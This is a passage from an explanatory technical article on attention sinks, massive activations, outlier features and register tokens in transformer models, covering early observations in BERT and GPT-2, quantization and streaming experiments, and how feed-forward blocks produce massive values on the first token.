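# Attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens in transformers

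## What attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens are

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models and many image models, split their input into small pieces called tokens and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. In a trained model, much of this attention goes to one or two tokens that carry almost no information, such as the first word of a text or a patch of plain background in a photograph. These tokens are called attention sinks. They often also hold a handful of internal numbers, called massive activations, that are thousands of times larger than the typical one. In image models, some background patches develop unusually long internal vectors. Adding a few register tokens, which are extra inputs that contain no part of the image, can make these long vectors form in the register tokens instead.

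Nobody designed sinks or massive activations. They appear in the course of ordinary training, and researchers disagree about what they do for the model.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a learned table. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, the vector has 4,096 entries. Many language models place a marker, the beginning-of-sequence or BOS token, at the start of every sequence. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide becomes HW/P² tokens, so a 224-by-224 image with 14-pixel patches becomes 256 tokens. Most vision transformers add one more, the [CLS] token, whose final vector represents the whole image.

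The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for the Llama family of models like this:

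new vector = old vector + block(normalized old vector)

A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given depth. The residual stream is the running sum to which every block adds its output. Because blocks only add to the stream, a very large number that one block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative.

Most current language models are pre-norm, which means that each block normalizes what it reads from the residual stream but not what it writes back. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries, all equal to 0.2, its root mean square is 0.2 and every entry becomes 1. If one entry is then changed to 2,622, the root mean square rises to about 41, so the large entry becomes 64 and the other 4,095 drop to about 0.005. The large entry nearly removes the others from the next block's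 input, although the residual stream still holds their original values.

An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads per layer, 1,024 in all. For every token, a head multiplies the normalized hidden state by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length, which gives a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights:

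α(i,j) = exp(logit(i,j)) / sum over m of exp(logit(i,m))

To get its output for token i, the head averages the value vectors using these weights. A final matrix maps the outputs of all heads back to full length, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

Language models restrict attention with a causal mask, which sets token i's attention logit to minus infinity for every token after i, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so later tokens can't affect its hidden state at any layer. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any patch can attend to any other.

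Softmax weights are positive and sum to one. Suppose a head compares a query with ten keys, and one key gets a logit of 4 while the other nine get 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the first key receives 54.6 / (54.6 + 9), or about 86% of the attention, and each of the others receives about 1.6%. If none of the keys were relevant to the query and all ten logits were 0, each key would still receive 10%. Most explanations of attention sinks start from the fact that a head cannot give every key zero weight.

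A key with a logit of 4 also receives a smaller share of the attention as the text grows. It gets 46% against 63 other keys with logits of 0, but only 5% against 999. To keep 86% against 999 such keys, it would need a logit of about 8.7.

### Measuring an attention sink

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which found that language models put a surprising amount of attention on the first few tokens of a text, regardless of what those tokens were. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many heads whatever its meaning. A character's name is not a sink if it gets a lot of attention because later sentences refer back to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats the mismatch between how much attention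 a token gets and how little it contributes as the essential property of a sink.

Most papers measure sinks with a rule from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the attention that the first token receives from every position in a sequence of T tokens:

average for a head = (1/T) × [α(1,1) + α(2,1) + … + α(T,1)]

A head passes if this average exceeds 0.3. The sink ratio is the share of heads across all layers that pass. On ordinary text, it was 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for LLaMA2-7B (roughly 950 of its 1,024 heads), 97% for Mistral-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B. The term "sink head" refers to a head that places most of its attention on the sink for most inputs, which is a little stricter than the 0.3 threshold.

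Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was strict but fairly insensitive to the length of the text. The ratio still tends to fall as sequences get longer, as expected from the softmax calculation, so they compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. A sink ratio is hard to interpret if the length and threshold aren't stated.

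*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) still uses the same formula. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the 0.3 threshold to Mamba, a type of sequence model without ordinary attention. To do this, it reconstructs an equivalent attention matrix for each channel.

Other rules can disagree with Gu's. Su and colleagues describe one that calls a token a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average token's total by some large factor, such as 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total is also 1, and no total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, this rule cannot find a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, while Gu's rule finds many in texts of 64 tokens.

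Either a BOS token or an ordinary word can serve as the sink. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) compares Llama-3.2-1B, whose sequences open with a BOS token, with Qwen2.5, whose sequences by default begin directly with the text. The sink is at the first position in both. This is usually the case, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) locates the sink in each model by finding the position with the largest activations, because in some of the models it studies that position is not the first.

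### Massive activations

Massive activations are defined by the values in hidden states, not by attention. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule of thumb that a single entry of a hidden state counts as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. They described this definition as loose but broad. It has two parts because a value of 100 would be unremarkable in a model whose typical entry is 10, and a ratio of 1,000 would mean little if the median were close to zero.

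In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activation magnitudes were 2,622 and 1,547, while the median was 0.2. The largest was therefore about 13,000 times the median. The tenth largest was 45.7, the hundredth largest was 10.6, and 99% were below about 1.1. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer of this model, and at most four of them are massive.

| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions | Tokens that carry them |
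|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | first token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | first token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

A "dimension" here is a position in the vector. In a given model, massive activations appear in the same dimensions whatever the input, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. They also occur in the middle layers of the network. In this model, an early feed-forward block produces them, and they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2. They stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink.

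The tokens with massive activations vary more between models than the dimensions do between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues found large values on the first token alone in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. In LLaMA2-7B they also appeared on the first period or newline, which is why that model shows four massive activations when the text contains either mark and two when it contains neither. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also appeared on other delimiters, on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of", and sometimes on a digit inside a date.

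All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study left out the BOS token by default. Restoring it did not change the pattern in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but some of Mixtral's massive activations moved onto the BOS token. Later work has largely confirmed the role of the first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models by placing it first. The token developed massive activations in 99.65% of cases for LLaMA2-7B, 98.40% for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.93% for Qwen3-8B. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts that the training data barely covered. The same tokens rarely developed massive activations in later positions, so the effect almost always comes from the position rather than the token itself.

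*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer design, in which most layers replace softmax attention with a linear variant that needs less compute. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the large values again concentrate on "Summer" and the first period.

Not every language model has massive activations, though. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied the same criterion to a wider range of models and found none in OLMo-2-7B with the BOS token in place. In Gemma-3 models, by contrast, activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, and the overflow produced infinities.

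Massive activations and attention sinks often occur on the same token, but a model can have one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with many sinks but almost no massive activations by changing the normalization. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that, in models that combine images and text, how closely the two appear to be related also depends on how massive activations are identified.

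### Outlier features are something else

Massive activations are easily confused with outlier features, an earlier finding. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022)
 found dimensions with unusually large values while trying to store language models in 8-bit numbers. In *LLM.int8()*, they called a dimension an outlier feature if it had values with a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of the positions in a sequence. In models with 6.7 billion parameters, these features affected about three quarters of all positions. A single sequence contained about 150,000 such values, all in six dimensions.

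If the hidden states of a text form a table with a row per token and a column per dimension, an outlier feature is a column whose values are large in magnitude in most rows, while a massive activation is a single cell. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, gives sample values from an outlier column: −60, −45, −51, −35, −20, −67. An ordinary column has values more like −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in columns 1415 and 2533 on only one or two tokens. In a text of 4,096 tokens, that is about 0.05% of positions, far below the 6% required for an outlier feature.

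Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether outlier features overlap with massive activations. Using a slightly stricter version of the 2022 criterion, they found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a dimension that carried massive activations. Results from removing outlier features therefore cannot be treated as results about massive activations.

### High-norm tokens and register tokens

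In vision transformers, the usual measure is the norm, or length, of a token's whole vector. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) plotted the norms of patch tokens at the output of DINOv2 ViT-g, a large image model trained without labels. Most norms fell between 0 and 100, and a small separate group lay far above. The researchers called tokens with norms above 150 high-norm tokens, or outlier tokens (unrelated to outlier features). These made up 2.37% of patches, about six in a sequence of 256. The researchers chose the cutoff by hand from the gap in the plot and warned that it can vary across models, whereas the criterion for massive activations is meant to be general.

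A vector can have a high norm without containing a massive activation. The vectors in this model have 1,536 entries, so one with every entry at 3.9 has a norm above 150. However, the large values in vision transformers are often concentrated in a few entries too. Sun, Chen and colleagues found fewer than four massive activations per image in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2. These appeared in fixed dimensions, but on patches that changed from image to image. They found none in MAE, a third image model, where one dimension was instead uniformly large across all tokens, which is much closer to an outlier feature.

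A register token is an extra input token with a learned starting vector that is the same for every image. Unlike everything described so far, it is added deliberately, so no threshold is needed to define it. It enters the sequence alongside the patches and takes part in attention at every layer, and the model discards it at the output. The [CLS] token enters in the same way, but the model keeps its final vector as the summary of the image. Darcet and colleagues used four register tokens in most of their experiments, and models trained with them no longer had high-norm patches at the output.

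### What a head takes from a sink

All of this leaves open what the attention on a sink accomplishes, and a small rearrangement of the head's output makes the question precise. Let a be the weight that a head gives to the sink for some query, and let v_sink be the sink's value vector. The other tokens share the remaining 1 − a, so the output is

a · v_sink + (1 − a) · (weighted mean of the other values)

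where the weights in the mean are the original ones divided by 1 − a, so that they again sum to one. Sun, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of split, with a sum over several sink tokens in place of the first term. In the softmax example a is 0.86, so the head adds 86% of the sink's value vector and only 14% of what it gathered from the other nine tokens.

Four readings of the sink correspond to four claims about this expression:

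- No-op: v_sink is close to zero, so a head with high a adds almost nothing to the residual stream.
- Constant bias: v_sink is fixed and not zero, so the head adds the same vector whatever the input, like the constant b in y = Wx + b.
- Limit on mixing: a is high across many heads, so little information passes between tokens and their vectors stay distinct through many layers.
- Storage: v_sink varies with the input, so the sink holds information about the text or image that other tokens can pick up.

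Some of these can be true together. The no-op is a special case of the constant bias in which the constant is zero, and in practice the difference between them is how long v_sink is compared with the other value vectors. The limit on mixing concerns only a, so it is compatible with any of the others. The constant bias requires a to be stable across queries as well as a fixed v_sink, because the head adds a · v_sink. If a rises from 0.2 for one query to 0.9 for the next, the size of the contribution changes even though its direction stays the same.

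The constant-bias and storage explanations contradict each other when applied to the same token, and an experiment can distinguish them. Replacing the sink's internal values with their average over many inputs (mean replacement) should do no harm if v_sink is constant, but should lower accuracy if the sink stores something that the model uses.

In a language model with a causal mask and a fixed BOS token, the first position cannot attend to any of the text that follows, so v_sink is identical for every input and cannot store information about it. A sink on a later period or newline could store such information, as could one in a vision transformer, where every patch and register token can attend to the whole image.

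## The first observations and why they were taken for artifacts

Researchers noticed attention sinks in 2019, about four years before the term existed. Several groups were plotting attention weights to find out what language models had learned about grammar. Many of the plots showed little except vertical stripes, because nearly every token attended to the same one or two tokens.

### Separators and first words

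In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues studied BERT, which Google had released the year before. BERT has no causal mask and learns by filling in hidden words. Its input consists of a [CLS] token, a passage, a [SEP] separator token, a second passage and another [SEP]. They ran 1,000 such inputs from Wikipedia through the model and recorded the attention in all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to [SEP]. Most inputs were 128 tokens long, so an even spread would have given the two separators about 1.6% between them.

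[SEP] gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This counts against the explanation that it gathers a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, since it would then need to attend broadly to the passage. In the tenth head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the most-attended word was the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that weren't nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues instead speculated that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op" for a head when its function doesn't apply.

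They tested the idea with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight measures how much the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. Since a head's output for token i is the sum of α(i,j) · v(j), the gradient is

∂L/∂α(i,j) = g(i) · v(j)

where g(i) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] were very small. A little more or less attention to it made almost no difference. The formula gives one reason why this could happen, which is that the value vector of [SEP] might be short. The test covers only small changes to one weight while the others stay fixed, so it can't predict what would happen if [SEP] disappeared.

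In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the head's part of the output matrix and compared the length of the result with the attention weight. The rank correlation between the two was −0.06 for ordinary tokens but −0.69 for [SEP], so the separators with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors. Weight and length largely cancelled out, and the [SEP] tokens contributed little to the output despite their weights. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. These measurements support the no-op reading, although a short vector that is the same in every text could still act as a small constant bias.

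GPT-2, which reads from left to right and has no separators, showed the same pattern on its first token. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) called it a null pattern and suggested giving models a dedicated null position. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of each sentence, and over 97% in some heads. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens, so the first token would have received about 14% if every token had spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Vig and Belinkov called the excess uninformative and excluded all attention to the first token from their analysis.

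*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found heads that attended more to nouns or negations after training on a particular task, but those weights were negligible next to the weights on [CLS] and [SEP]. It attributed the stripes that these two tokens produced in attention maps to BERT's original training rather than to linguistic reasoning. Clark and colleagues were more cautious about dismissing the pattern. They also found it in a second version of BERT, and took this as evidence of a systematic cause rather than an accident of one training run.

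### A few dimensions with too much influence

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) came across the activity in the hidden states while testing, in *All Bark and No Bite*, whether cosine similarity is a good measure of how alike two words are to a model. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In the final layer of GPT-2, the similarity of two random words averaged 0.885 out of 1. They found that one to five "rogue dimensions" were responsible for the similarity in each of the four models they tested.

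In the final layer of XLNet, a model with 768 dimensions, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two vectors that both have 180 in that dimension and random values of typical size in the others have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, whatever the words mean. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that the similarity was an artifact of the measure. When they rescaled every dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, similarity scores agreed better with human judgements in almost every layer.

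The rogue dimensions also took distinctive values at full stops and at the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between two tokens was above 0.99 in the first position and 0.62 elsewhere. Sun, Chen and colleagues later found massive activations at the first position and at full stops in LLaMA2-7B. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) had already reported outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa, describing them in its title as artifacts.

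In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) removed such dimensions from BERT. BERT is a post-norm model, and each of its layers ends with a normalization that multiplies every dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for dimensions where both values were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two, 308 and 381. They set the scaling factor and bias of both dimensions to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters.

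The loss on hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, therefore rose from about 10 to 93. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Given a passage about the release of the film *Ghostbusters* with the phrase "comedy, [hidden word], and horror", the intact RoBERTa filled in "action" and the altered one filled in "dinner". Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions had almost no effect in either model.

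Timkey and van Schijndel had reported a seemingly opposite result, that zeroing the dominant dimensions in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. But they removed a dimension from only one late layer at a time. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that removal from BERT's last layer alone was harmless, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. The two results are consistent if these dimensions affect computation inside the network but have little direct effect on the output.

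With a modest amount of further training, BERT could also make up for most of the loss of the two dimensions on the tasks tested. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both dimensions after training the model on a specific task, its score fell by as much as 44.1 points out of 100, but no task lost more than 2.9 points when they removed them before that training.

### A nuisance for low-precision arithmetic

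Engineers ran into the same values when they tried to shrink models by quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. The simplest scheme divides a whole table of activations by one step size, chosen so that the largest magnitude maps to 127. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation is 2,622, so the step is about 20.6 and every activation with a magnitude below 10.3 rounds to zero. Only about a hundred of the roughly 40,000 activations in a short sentence would remain nonzero.

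*Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) reported that converting BERT's weights and activations to 8 bits lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 83.06 to 71.03. Converting only the weights did not hurt the score, so the loss came from the activations. Keeping one type of activation at a time in full precision showed that most of the loss came from the residual stream after the feed-forward blocks, where a few dimensions held very large values, often on the [SEP] token.

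Bondarenko and colleagues found that these outliers produced large query-key products in the next attention block, which made most tokens attend to [SEP]. Citing the no-op idea of Clark and colleagues, they hypothesized that this attention pattern helps the model predict and that the outliers only make it possible. This was an early link between the large values and the attention pattern. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) later argued that outliers arise as models learn to leave the residual stream unchanged. The remedies from 2021, however, treated the outliers as a problem of number formats. One stored the affected activations in 16 bits, and another used separate step sizes for groups of dimensions.

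Dettmers and colleagues took a similar approach with larger models. They kept the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and converted the rest to 8. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the simplest 8-bit scheme raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while the mixed scheme kept it at 12.45. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random dimensions.

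### The streaming experiment

Xiao, Tian and colleagues ran into the problem in 2023 while trying to keep a chatbot running indefinitely. As a language model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. An obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens, say the last 1,024. This seems safe because the opening words of a book are rarely needed to predict a word on page 200.

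In practice, the model broke down as soon as the first tokens left the cache. Xiao and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. It was 5,158.07 when the cache held only the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the 1,020 most recent ones. Perplexity rose less in other models. The next table gives perplexities on a longer collection of books, with the total cache size fixed for each model.

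| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First two kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues recommended keeping four initial tokens and wrote that models generally use several as sinks, but in their table only Llama-2-7B needed more than one. They suspected that models spread the sink over several tokens when the training texts have no consistent first token. Llama-2's developers had added a BOS token before cutting the texts into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary word.

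With the first four tokens kept in the cache, the models ran stably over 4 million tokens. Llama-2-70B-Chat correctly answered 91.37% of a continuous stream of easy science questions, about the same as when it received them one by one. When the cache held only recent tokens, it answered 0.12% correctly. Keeping the four tokens did not let the models use text that had been dropped from the cache. In a test with a cache of 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 75.3% when the answer lay 1,840 tokens back and zero when it lay 2,300 back.

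Xiao and colleagues attributed the collapse to the softmax. In all but the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B, the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token. Discarding that first token removes the largest term from the softmax's denominator, so all the other weights grow. If a head gives the sink 86% of its attention, the remaining tokens' share rises from 14% to 100%, and the head adds about seven times as much of their content to the residual stream as it did in training. The oldest token left in the cache presumably can't take over as the sink, because its key and value were computed when it was in the middle of the text. Recomputing the whole window for every new token, which gives the window a true first token again, worked well but was up to 22 times slower.

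The researchers replaced the first four tokens with newlines to test whether the opening words mattered for their meaning or their position. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as the 5.40 with the original words, so position matters far more than meaning. Newlines can attract massive activations of their own, but this is little reason to doubt the result for LLaMA2-13B, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on the first token.

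The newline test doesn't explain how the model recognizes the first position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) links first-token attention in GPT-2's first layer to normalization and to position embeddings, which are vectors added to the input to mark each position. Llama-2 has no such embeddings and encodes only relative distances between tokens, so it must recognize the first token in some other way. The test also doesn't show what the sink contributes to the heads' output. A newline in first position supplies a key that absorbs attention and a value vector that the heads add to their output. The recovery would look the same whether that value vector was negligible or a constant that later layers rely on.

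Xiao and colleagues proposed that sinks exist to hold surplus attention. They argued that because a head can't give every token zero weight, the model learns to put unneeded attention somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because all later tokens can attend to them. The idea of surplus attention also fits BERT and the background patches that Darcet and colleagues had just described in vision transformers. The explanation for why the first tokens become sinks is weaker. BERT has no causal mask, so every token is equally visible, and [SEP] stands out only because every input contains it. Even in a language model, every token except the first can attend to the second, yet three of the four models in the table needed only the first token.

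### Which meanings of "artifact" survived

Vig and Belinkov treated first-token attention as a flaw in attention maps, and the removal tests don't contradict them. A large attention weight on a sink does exaggerate how much a head takes from it, as Kobayashi and colleagues showed for [SEP]. The removal tests don't contradict Timkey and van Schijndel's claim about cosine similarity either. Both claims are about how to interpret a model, and neither implies that the model could work without the activity it describes.

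The quantization researchers were right that outliers waste precision, and *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) still calls outliers and sinks "central obstacles" to low-bit models. Tests by Kovaleva and colleagues and by Dettmers and colleagues refuted the idea that outliers are numerical noise. But those tests removed whole dimensions from every token, so they reveal little about massive activations, which occur on only one or two tokens. Zeroing is also crude, because changing a value from 180 to 0 gives later layers an input unlike anything they received in training. That could do damage even if the value was 180 for every text and so carried no information.

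The idea that the sink is a harmless default is only partly right. The first token's meaning hardly matters, but discarding the token ruined Llama-2's performance. This is consistent with the small gradients that Clark and colleagues measured in BERT, because the gradient test changes only the attention weight on the sink, whereas discarding the sink increases all the other weights. All of these experiments removed sinks or outliers from trained models that had learned to rely on them, so they can't show whether a model trained without them from the start would be worse.

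## How a token comes to carry a massive activation

When the first token of a text enters a Llama model, its vector looks like any other token's. A few layers later, one or two of its 4,096 entries are in the thousands. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked these entries block by block through Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early blocks produce the large values, the middle blocks barely change them, and a few late blocks remove them.

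### Rise, plateau and fall

The researchers numbered attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations come from block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2. Before block 4, the first token's largest entries are about the same size as those of other tokens. Block 4 then outputs a vector with extreme values in a few dimensions, and the model adds this vector to the residual stream.

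The residual stream then carries the values through the middle layers, where each block typically adds only a thousandth to a hundredth of the massive activation to these dimensions. For a value of 2,622, that would be about 3 to 26 per block. Block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, then outputs values about as large as the massive activations but with the opposite sign, which returns the total to the normal range.

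| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Only feed-forward blocks write the massive activations, but attention blocks do some of the cancelling. In Qwen3-14B, a single attention block does all of it. How feed-forward blocks produce massive activations therefore can't fully explain how models remove them.

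### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

The feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and neuron i has two vectors of input weights, a gate vector g(i) and an "up" vector u(i). It also has an output weight w(k,i) for every dimension k of the residual stream. If h is the token's normalized hidden state, the block's output in dimension k is

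output(k) = sum over i of w(k,i) × SiLU(g(i) · h) × (u(i) · h)

where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero, so SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. For tokens that receive massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU barely changed its input, so they replaced SiLU(x) with x. Each neuron then multiplies two linear functions of h, and the output becomes a quadratic form:

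output(k) ≈ hᵀ U h, where U = sum over i of w(k,i) × g(i) u(i)ᵀ

Averaging U with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix S without changing the value of hᵀ U h. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the output is a sum of squared projections, each multiplied by an eigenvalue. In dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ was orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Other dimensions had no such outlier. If s is the eigenvector that belongs to λ, with length 1, the other terms are negligible and

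output(k) ≈ λ × (s · h)²

RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The dot product s · h is therefore √d × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, and squaring it gives

output(k) ≈ λ × d × cos²θ

The preprint gives this last line as λ × √d × cos θ, which does not follow from the squared projection in the previous line.

The block can produce a very large value for one token without changing the others much. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a token with a cosine of 0.1 gets an output of about 41λ. Raising the cosine 9 times, to 0.9, raises the output 81 times, to about 3,318λ. A vector in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, so its output averages only about λ. Writing a value of 2,622 at a cosine of 0.9 would require a λ of about 0.8, so a token in a random direction would get about 0.8 on average in the same dimension.

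The large values also appear together and in nearly fixed proportions, because the dimensions that carry them share almost the same s. The weights of LLaMA2-7B suggest a reason for this, since the large eigenvalues come from neurons with unusually large output weights and with gate and up vectors that point in nearly the same direction. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies neuron 7890 in layer 2 as one such "super neuron". Most of its output weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the one for dimension 2533. If a single neuron produces most of the output in the affected dimensions, they all respond to the same direction, and the ratio between two massive activations is the ratio between that neuron's output weights for them.

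### Why the first token sets it off

The amplifier explains why the values are so large, but a token has to point along s to trigger it. In the earlier vocabulary test, 98.4% to 99.9% of vocabulary items, depending on the model, developed massive activations in the first position, but the same items rarely did so later in a text. Whatever turns a token towards s must therefore work for almost any vocabulary item.

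Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head, and each head's output is just the token's own value vector. The queries and keys have no effect. Adding up the heads gives

attention output for the first token = M × h

where M is a single matrix built from the value and output weights. M is the same for every text, so training can shape it to turn first tokens towards s. The rare characters that failed to develop massive activations had input vectors close to their random starting values, presumably because training had hardly updated them.

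The fixed matrix is only part of an explanation, because the same value and output weights apply to every later token, as do the same feed-forward blocks and normalization. But later tokens receive a mixture of several value vectors, and Li and colleagues trace the first token's special status to this mixing. If a head averages n unrelated value vectors with equal weights, the average has only 1/n of their variance. The first token would keep all of the variance, while the tenth would keep a tenth of it.

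They measured this in LLaMA2-7B by feeding it random tokens and comparing, across inputs, the attention output of the second layer, which contains neuron 7890. The variation was exceptionally high at the first position and fell sharply after it. They avoided a fixed BOS token because its output would be the same for every input, so its variance would be zero. Variance describes a collection of inputs, but a neuron receives one vector at a time, so it could respond only to how far that vector lies from the average.

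One of their experiments manipulated this distance directly. They took a token at index 10 and moved its attention output o away from the average output μ:

new output = μ + c × (o − μ)

As c increased, the token became an attention sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not have this effect, so the output's distance from the average matters more than its length. In another experiment, they blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a sink in both LLaMA2-7B and Llama-3-8B. This result fits the fixed-matrix explanation equally well, because the blocked token receives only its own value vector. The first experiment supports the variance account more strongly, because the token still attended to the rest of the text.

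However, neuron 7890 responds to one direction, and first tokens of different texts could lie far from the average in different directions. Li and colleagues found that the first token was closely aligned with the neuron's gate vector, but a difference in variance does not by itself explain this alignment.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) give evidence of a shared direction. They found that, after LLaMA2-7B's first attention block, a plane could separate the vectors of first tokens from those of all later tokens. A single neuron in the first feed-forward block also separated them perfectly. The first layer therefore marks the first token consistently, and a neuron in the next layer can turn the mark into a massive activation.

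### Repeated words as a natural experiment

Yona and colleagues were trying to explain why some language models eventually produce unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word indefinitely. Researchers had observed this failure in ChatGPT, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2.

Repeating one word many times tests the explanation for the first token's massive activation, because it removes the effect of mixing without changing the attention mask. Most of the value vectors that a head averages are then nearly identical, so averaging them changes little, however the head distributes its attention. LLaMA2's position encoding doesn't prevent this, because it affects queries and keys but not values.

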